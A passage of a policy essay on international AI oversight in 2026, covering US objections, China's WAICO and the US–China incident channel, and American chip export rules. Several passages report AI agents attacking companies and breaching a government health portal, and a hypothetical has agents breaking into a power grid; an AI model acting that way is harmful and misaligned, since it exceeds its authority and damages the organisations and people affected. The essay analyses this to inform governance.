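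Inspectors might not need a warrant to enter some laboratories, because the owners might consent. Amodei has called for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier laboratories, and Roytburg reports that Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported his appeal. A company that consents has little basis for a Fourth Amendment objection, but it can't consent on behalf of an intelligence agency that uses its building. The Constitution therefore mainly affects how an agreement takes effect in the United States. It would seriously hinder surprise visits and limits that change by vote, but it hardly affects scientific advice or voluntary tests.

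### The lead over China

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that whoever wins in superintelligence wins. If he is right about superintelligence, even a safe and fair agreement could look like a bad deal to the leading country. In the relative-gains formula, U = V − k(W − V), V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. An agreement that narrows the leader's advantage can therefore lower U even if it raises V.

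Suppose that a limit on training spares each country an accident that would cost it 5. The limit also takes away 3 units of the leader's advantage, and the rival gains them. The leader's benefit is then V = 5 − 3 = 2, and the rival's is W = 5 + 3 = 8. For the leader,

U = 2 − 6k,

which is negative once k is greater than one third. A government that believed the winner would take everything would give k a much higher value than that. It would also worry about uneven compliance, since American companies work under the eyes of courts and a free press, and a secret Chinese project might not.

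The American case for refusing a limit depends on the limit narrowing the gap with China. A verified limit that stopped both countries where they stood would preserve the American lead. Trump says that lead is large, which makes such a limit more attractive to Washington. But Washington would need good evidence that China had stopped too.

Critics also doubt that a lead brings safety. Nonzero's newsletter argues that as a race to superintelligence nears its end, the country in second place has a growing incentive to cripple the leader's AI development by any means, including force. If that is right, the leader has to weigh the risk of war against the value of winning. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) complains that once the administration treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, it can call any slowing of American AI strategically dangerous.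 The complaint is fair, although the rivalry could be real even if the administration exaggerates it.

At the September session Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and blamed it on the companies' choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman agreed at least that OpenAI was not trapped, saying it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. But ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week before the session. Companies' promises to slow down on their own are therefore unlikely to persuade a government that fears falling behind.

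This objection has little to do with several of the tasks on the laboratories' list, because reporting an incident or agreeing on how to test for a dangerous ability doesn't hold either country back much. The administration seems to accept this in practice. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the administration was discussing an incident notification system with China in the same week that Trump denounced global control.

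### Slow or restrictive rules

In Delhi, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades out of fear. He also argued that rules built around speculative risks protect established companies, because newcomers find the rules harder to meet, and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. The G20 ministers made a milder version of this argument when they asked governments to consider the opportunity cost of delayed adoption.

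An international body could make the delay worse. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. Technical limits on AI become outdated quickly, so slow procedures would suit them badly.

Safety restrictions can also make an emergency harder for defenders to handle, though the example here is one company's experience. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports his conclusion that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself.

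The same attack also weakens the objection that AI's harms are hypothetical. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised governments at the G20 meeting to regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm. By then, according to InfoCom's report, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked organisations. This harm is actual, so Huang's test would allow some regulation of it.

Kratsios said that lack of trust was one of the two main things holding back AI adoption in the United States, and that earning trust required frameworks to protect the public interest, including regulation. He meant national frameworks, but critics can apply his reasoning to international ones. If outside checks make people more willing to use AI, a credible international test might help an American company sell its products abroad.

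National legislatures are slow too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for stronger national law and compares political institutions trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. A negotiator could treat the same worry as a reason to give an international body a narrow technical task and a quick way to revise its methods, though this would make the body somewhat less accountable.

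The laboratories' support for oversight is only limited evidence in its favor. They know their models better than most governments do, so their warnings are worth hearing. But they are also the established companies that Kratsios says heavy regulation protects, and Axios expected Amodei's proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its dominance. Designers of an oversight system could reduce that suspicion by requiring expensive tests only for the most capable models.

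### Distrust of the United Nations

American officials object to the UN in particular as well as to global governance in general. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that in 2025 Washington called the UN the wrong place to manage AI and said it would rather work with like-minded countries. In Delhi Kratsios complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Kratsios On AI*, from the American Lexington Institute, defends his 2025 speech as a welcome refusal to let the UN dictate policy to the United States.

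The most persuasive form of the US objection to UN oversight is that every state can join the UN, including rivals that might use an oversight body to learn American secrets or slow American companies. If the United States expects China to bargain in bad faith, it has little reason to give China a say over American laboratories.

The administration's dislike of international bodies extends beyond AI. In October 2026 it imposed broad sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Știrile ProTV's *Trump, Putin și Xi Jinping, front comun împotriva Curții Penale Internaționale* reports that in November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction. Chinese and Russian media had received the declaration, according to the article, but no American version had appeared. The declaration does not mention AI, but it makes it look unlikely that the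 administration will change its view of international authority soon.

Some of the fear of UN control is misplaced. The United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution on AI, and the General Assembly can only recommend what states should do. The UN would gain authority over American laboratories only through a treaty that the United States chose to join. Pressure from non-binding resolutions is a more realistic worry, and the United States thought such resolutions useful enough to draft one in 2024. Objections to the UN do not by themselves rule out a smaller body with its own members and voting rules.

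### What the refusal leaves open

The administration has been willing to oversee AI itself but has refused to share that authority with outsiders. Kratsios told the Council that it had worked with frontier laboratories on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws. It has also been willing to use the force of law. Trump boasted of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and Roytburg reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of its Mythos model.

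Cooperation can start with voluntary testing. American testers could compare methods with foreign institutes, or agree with them on what counts as a pass, without showing anyone a model. At the September session, Kratsios himself said that international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices.

The United States is also open to standards. In Delhi, Kratsios announced an initiative, which he wanted industry to lead, on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). But his warning about "drift" has some basis, because voluntary standards can become binding later, as international food standards did when a trade agreement adopted them. A proposal aimed at Washington would do well to state that no standard creates a legal duty unless each government separately agrees.

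The administration also likes coalitions it leads. At the Delhi summit, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The two countries promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship". Partners in such a group could share test results more safely than the whole UN could, since fewer rivals would see them. But they would still depend on American decisions. Business Standard reports that in 2026 the United States briefly used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic technology. A coalition without China also could not check Chinese laboratories, which worry Washington most.

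Trump has even proposed a form of international verification. In September 2025 he pledged to promote a trusted AI system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, according to a news summary carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. No public design or treaty text appears to have followed by early December 2026. The pledge would fit well with Amodei's request for agreements against AI-assisted biological weapons, and supporters of oversight could ask the administration who would run the system, what data it would use and whether it would cover American laboratories.

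## What China accepts, and its direct channel with Washington

China publicly supports putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which sounds like the opposite of the Trump administration's position. In 2026 it founded an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. In its main documents, China calls for dialogue, training and common standards, but does not offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese models or data centres. On the most serious risks, it has focused on a direct channel with the United States that gives no authority to anyone else.

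### What China's documents ask for

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, and calls for developing countries to have a bigger say. It also calls on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposes using AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs. The Initiative recommends tests matched to a system's level of risk, but does not call for an outside body to run them.

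China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it suggests that countries share information about threats and work on emergency responses. This is the closest the plan comes to oversight, and each government would still decide what to share.

China had already brought part of this programme to the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution, drafted by China, on building AI capacity in developing countries. Like the American resolution of March 2024, it covers only non-military AI.

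Regional texts follow a similar pattern. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, agreed to coordinate AI rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In September 2026 Xi told the BRICS group of emerging economies that he wanted a global framework based on consensus, The Tribune's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns* reported. Under a consensus rule, China could block any decision it disliked.

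China's support for the UN fits with this insistence on sovereignty. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states and bars the organisation from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through Security Council enforcement, which China can veto. By UN-centred governance, Beijing seems to mean that every state joins the discussion, not necessarily that UN officials may enter a laboratory.

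China accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it has opened some civilian nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its attachment to sovereignty therefore does not prove that it would always refuse AI inspectors, although they would also have to deal with Chinese data and secrecy law. But the United States accepts the same chemical inspections, and nobody has offered China a reciprocal arrangement for AI.

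### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said then that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Their signatures brought the total to at least 34.

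The agreement creates WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's objectives as wider cooperation, better access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical systems. Xinhua's reports on the launch mention no power to inspect, license or give orders, no voting rule, and no date for the agreement to take effect. Based on these accounts, WAICO would exercise research and advice, the mildest of Bradley and Kelley's types of authority, and perhaps some agenda-setting.

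Xi presented the organisation mainly as a service to developing countries. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that he announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for these countries in his speech at the launch. He also wanted AI to stay under human control, and he opposed stretching national security in AI or putting one country's security above that of others. He made those remarks against the background of American limits on chip exports.

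Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." His attendance gave WAICO some standing but did not make it a UN body.

WAICO is unlikely to acquire inspectors with its current membership. The United States is not a member, so the inspectors would work mostly in China. China would bear almost all of the loss of sovereignty and learn nothing about its main rival.

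### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development. Guo did not discuss the pace of development or name any terms on which China might slow down.

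Amodei had made it easy for Beijing to refuse. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips so that the United States would stay ahead. Mint's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEOs call to curb Chinas AI development* reports that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Days before, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which China's commerce ministry denied. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asks in the same report what safety cooperation would look like for Beijing if Washington keeps restricting its access to computing power.

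It is hard to tell from this episode whether Beijing objects to any slowdown or only to one that would keep it in second place. Chinese officials do acknowledge the risks. Mint notes that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But he was writing about risk management, which a government can improve at home without limiting what its laboratories build.

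### Willingness or cheap support

On a generous reading, China wants international governance and would accept real duties if the United States did too. A sceptic would say that China can safely praise UN governance because the United States is certain to block it.

The sceptic's argument is easy to put in numbers. Let R be the goodwill a state earns by supporting a proposal, C what the proposal would cost it if adopted, and p the chance of adoption. Support pays whenever

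R > pC.

Suppose the goodwill is worth 1 unit to China and it would lose 20 from inspections. If American opposition keeps the chance of adoption at 2 per cent, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than the goodwill is worth. If Washington changed its mind and the chance rose to 25 per cent, the expected loss would be 5, and an insincere supporter would start to find faults in the text.

China would also support the proposal at 2 per cent if it were sincere, so its speeches can't show whether it is. Its actions when something is at stake are better evidence. China did not join the mostly European call for binding safety measures in September 2026, and it endorsed the G20 principles, which favour existing rules over new regulators. Both choices support the sceptical view, though China may have had other reasons, such as keeping the G20 together. WAICO is consistent with the G20 principles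 if it only trains officials and drafts guidelines.

China has been more willing to cooperate on incidents, and has agreed to a channel for reporting them. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, argued that a verbal promise would not be enough. It called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if either side fails to do so. This official commentary is not an offer, but the Chinese government would have little reason to air such demands if it wanted only a gesture.

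The generous reading is plausible for exchanges of information, but almost nothing supports it for inspection. Washington could find out more by proposing a small reciprocal step, such as letting testers from each country watch the other's evaluation of one model. China could make an easy offer of its own by inviting outsiders to test the models whose weights its companies already publish, but that would reveal little about how it would treat the models it keeps private.

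### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

China and the United States first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when Xi met Joe Biden in San Francisco. They held one round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate dialogues, while Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology.

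That November, the White House recorded in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI dialogue did not resume for more than two years after Geneva, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange, held in the United States in September, in the days before Xi's state visit. Both could speak for their leaders, which may avoid the Geneva problem. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first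 dialogue on AI* (2026). With AI on the trade agenda, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also interrupt talks about accidents.

At the summit, the United States and China agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China published its version the next day. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

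In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected China and the United States to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later the channel was still not working, and the governments mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

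The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. When he returned, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The promise was still a change from September, when Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

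The next session of the official dialogue was due on the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published shortly beforehand. It is unclear whether it took place.

### Where the two accounts differ

The September texts match closely apart from vocabulary. The November accounts have less in common.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
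| Subject (September) | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting (September) | By November | In November |
| Incidents (September) | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Terminology (September) | Both countries will use "SI" | "AI" throughout |
| Human control (November) | No major military action by SI without a human being | AI should always remain under human control |
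| Further steps (November) | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

The disagreement over terminology is harmless as long as everyone knows that SI means AI. But if a treaty used the term "superintelligence", a state could later claim that the text doesn't cover its current models, because the word normally means a system far more capable than people.

The difference over military use matters more. In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding rests on his account, and neither government appears to have put it in writing. In Xinhua's version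 of the meeting, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi says the two sides should work together to keep AI under human control but does not mention weapons or military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Even Bessent's wording leaves its scope open. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, while "major military actions" probably would not. Being "involved" could mean planning an attack for a week or approving a list of targets in ten seconds. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was also brief and had no inspectors to verify it, but it was written down and concerned one identifiable decision. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, designers of an oversight agreement should treat it as a subject the two governments are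 willing to discuss, not as a commitment.

### Why rivals prefer a direct channel

A direct channel involves no delegation in Bradley and Kelley's sense, because the two governments exchange messages without giving anyone else authority to judge them. No foreign official enters a data centre, and each side chooses what to disclose. A government that fears leaks also has only one recipient to worry about, instead of a staff drawn from dozens of countries.

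Both countries also benefit about equally if the channel prevents an accident from becoming a war, so the agreement is attractive even to a state that cares a great deal about its rival's gains. A limit on training would rarely benefit both sides so evenly.

Leaving is easy too, because a government can stop answering. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. An easy exit makes it safer to join, but the channel may then fail in the kind of crisis governments created it to handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, is more hopeful. He told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tension rises, though he thought its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

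Many American specialists expect little more than this for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### What the channel cannot do

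The channel would be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Washington calls to say that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company has shut the agents down. Beijing cannot check either statement through the channel, so it would want the company's logs, which might reveal secret methods and how to repeat the intrusion.

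A call still carries some information, especially if it comes early. Say Beijing at first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. It expects Washington to call and claim an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents, but also in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, since an attacker has reason to lie. After the call, the chance of a deliberate attack is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14,

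so Beijing is only slightly reassured. Now suppose Washington calls before China has noticed anything and explains how to remove the agents. An attacker would rarely do that. If Beijing expects such a warning after 50 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 2 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the governments should agree on deadlines and technical details as well as on a telephone number.

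A government can't give early warning of an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. American testing was still voluntary in September, so warnings from Washington might depend on whether a company chose to tell the government about an incident.

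The threshold for a call is hard to set. Chan expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo would also count an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Under his definition, officials would hear about dangerous behaviour more often before anyone was hurt, but they would have to handle many more calls. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would quickly refer an incident involving nuclear command systems to the leaders.

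The channel also binds nobody outside the two governments, and it may not bind them either, since neither has published any penalty for staying silent. It could not stop a laboratory in a third country, or somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards. Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, would have to hope that Washington or Beijing passed on any warning.

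## What states without frontier laboratories gain and lose

Like Australia, most countries have no laboratory that could cause a serious AI incident, but such an incident could still harm their hospitals, power grids and official websites. An international body that tested models and passed on warnings would give their governments information they can't get alone, and probably a vote, and it would have few secrets to inspect in their countries. Leading states can therefore reasonably suspect that these governments support oversight because they would give up little. But many of these governments already live with foreign control over their AI, and a new body could reduce that control or add to it.

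### How few states hold the chips and models

The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power needed for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. Companies in those two countries have also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. The computing figure uses data from June 2025, so the share may have changed.

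Many other governments are now paying for "sovereign AI", meaning data centres, models or datasets of their own. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index counts such projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. India has the most, with 11, but 40 per cent of the countries back only one.

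The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed government investment, though the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a $3.54 billion budget and more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips, whereas a computing centre for African researchers at the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million.

About two thirds of the models that countries have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger national models. It uses 33 billion parameters at a time, and its makers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

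6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

An international limit of 10²⁶ operations would be 50 times higher. South Korea could accept it today and still train a model like this one.

### Why the same inspection costs some states more

Suppose an international body tests frontier models and inspects the largest data centres. A state without a frontier laboratory has no frontier weights or secret training methods to expose. It gives up the right to make final decisions about projects it can't yet carry out. In return, it learns about models that its citizens use but its officials can't examine.

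The American government can already test American models if it chooses to, so the body's findings about them would add little. It would mainly gain evidence about Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government would mainly gain evidence about American ones, so each needs the other to join.

Suppose an international body inspects the laboratories of the leaders that join it, and publishes its findings. Reliable findings about one leader's laboratories are worth 3 units to any other state, and the inspected leader loses 2. If both leaders, the United States and China, join, each gets 3 − 2 = 1, while a state that only uses AI gets 6. If only the United States joins, it gets −2, while China and the user state get 3 each. Each leader is therefore better off staying out, whatever the other does.

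The body could encourage the two leading states to join by sharing its findings only with members. A leader that stayed out would get none of them, so once its rival had joined, it would do better to join too. Neither would want to join first, but a treaty could solve that by taking effect only when both had ratified it. The incentive depends on the other members not passing the findings to outsiders, which is hard to guarantee in a body with dozens of members.

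The table assumes that the body can test, inspect and set limits on training.

| State | What inspectors could see | Authority it would give up | What it would gain | When it would probably benefit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Many of the most capable private models and largest data centres | The final say over its leading companies | Evidence about Chinese laboratories | If checks in China are equally thorough |
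| China | Unpublished models, training methods and data centres | Control over foreign access to its sites and data | Evidence about American laboratories | If the United States is bound too and the limits don't keep China in second place |
| Middle power with chips and some developers (France, Britain, India) | Smaller models, national data centres and some defence uses | Freedom to build frontier models later | Test results and influence over standards | If the limits leave it room to catch up |
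| State that only uses AI | Foreign-owned data centres, if it hosts any | Some control over its territory and domestic rules | Warnings, test results and a vote | Nearly always for advice and testing, less surely for inspection |

Middle powers would gain and lose different things from international oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, so Britain would learn less from an international body than India would. Britain also hosts much of Google DeepMind, so inspectors there might see frontier work that belongs to an American company.

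### What these states asked for in 2026

Governments without frontier laboratories have asked for a voice in AI governance and for access to the technology. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses evidence and can't inspect anyone, so these governments gave up almost nothing by voting for it.

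The declaration from the Delhi summit the same month called for wider access to AI resources through voluntary measures. A government that mainly wants affordable computing may prefer China's offer of training places, or membership of an American supply-chain group, to a body that only inspects. Designers of an oversight body who want broad membership may have to offer shared computing or technical help as well as safety.

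The mostly European group that called in September for binding safety measures wanted more actual oversight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had made a broader case for middle-power cooperation at Davos in January. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies).

Government spending suggests that independence matters at least as much as oversight. CNAS (2026) attributes much of the interest in sovereign AI to fear that Washington will change the rules, restrict access or use dependence as leverage. Yet more than three fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such mixtures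 of domestic and foreign technology "partial sovereignty".

Partial control can still be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and although the model performs below the frontier, the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's models. A government with such a model can keep some sensitive work within the country while relying on foreign models for the rest.

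### The American chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the United States released a rule that controls how data centres in other countries may use advanced American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, published it on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been renting them abroad, and the rule is meant to stop this.

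One part of the US rule applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, South Korea used up to 1,536 H200s to train A.X K1.

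Suppliers must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, because an operator who later starts providing the restricted service needs American authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. A Malaysian company may therefore need permission from Washington to take on a new Chinese customer, even if it owns the machines.

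The other part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Officials reviewing an application will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

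The licences could make sovereign AI harder to achieve. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the rule would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including sovereign AI projects. Firms that rent from an American cloud company would be less affected. If he is right, the rule encourages the dependence that these projects are meant to reduce.

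Washington had some grounds for concern. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its local subsidiary found unused server racks without the chips. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said his country did not want to be a transit point for such goods and would examine data centres more closely. Singapore said it did not condone companies using the country to evade other states' laws.

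Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US chip rule could, in the worst case, take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply but asked for evidence that tenants had re-exported chips.

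Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose the American-controlled chips they hold. The analyst Royce Tan says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some only rent out space and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Tan wants a secure reporting system that identifies the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. International inspectors would also have to deal with confidentiality agreements and with operators that may not know their end users.

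On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies. But it would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said those conditions required American firms to export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States. The law firms' accounts of the November rule do not mention this requirement, so he may have been describing a separate demand.

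Brazilian officials considered negotiating or contesting the US restrictions on chip sales, but acknowledged that American control of the supply gives Washington great influence, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the restrictions may affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the American security argument is serious but objects that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. China condemned the restrictions and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

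None of these five countries delegated anything in Bradley and Kelley's sense. The United States imposed the conditions through its control of the chips. Malaysia will now collect information that an international inspector might have requested, but it has no vote on the rule. It might therefore prefer an international body, provided the United States accepted that body's checks in place of its own. Otherwise Malaysian data centres could face both sets of checks.

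The rule also formally cancels a Biden-era rule that nobody had enforced. The earlier rule would have capped computing power in dozens of "middle tier" countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). India and Poland are better off without the caps. But two American administrations sorted countries differently in under two years, which gives even the countries that benefited a reason to want chips that Washington can't control.

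### Unequal duties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

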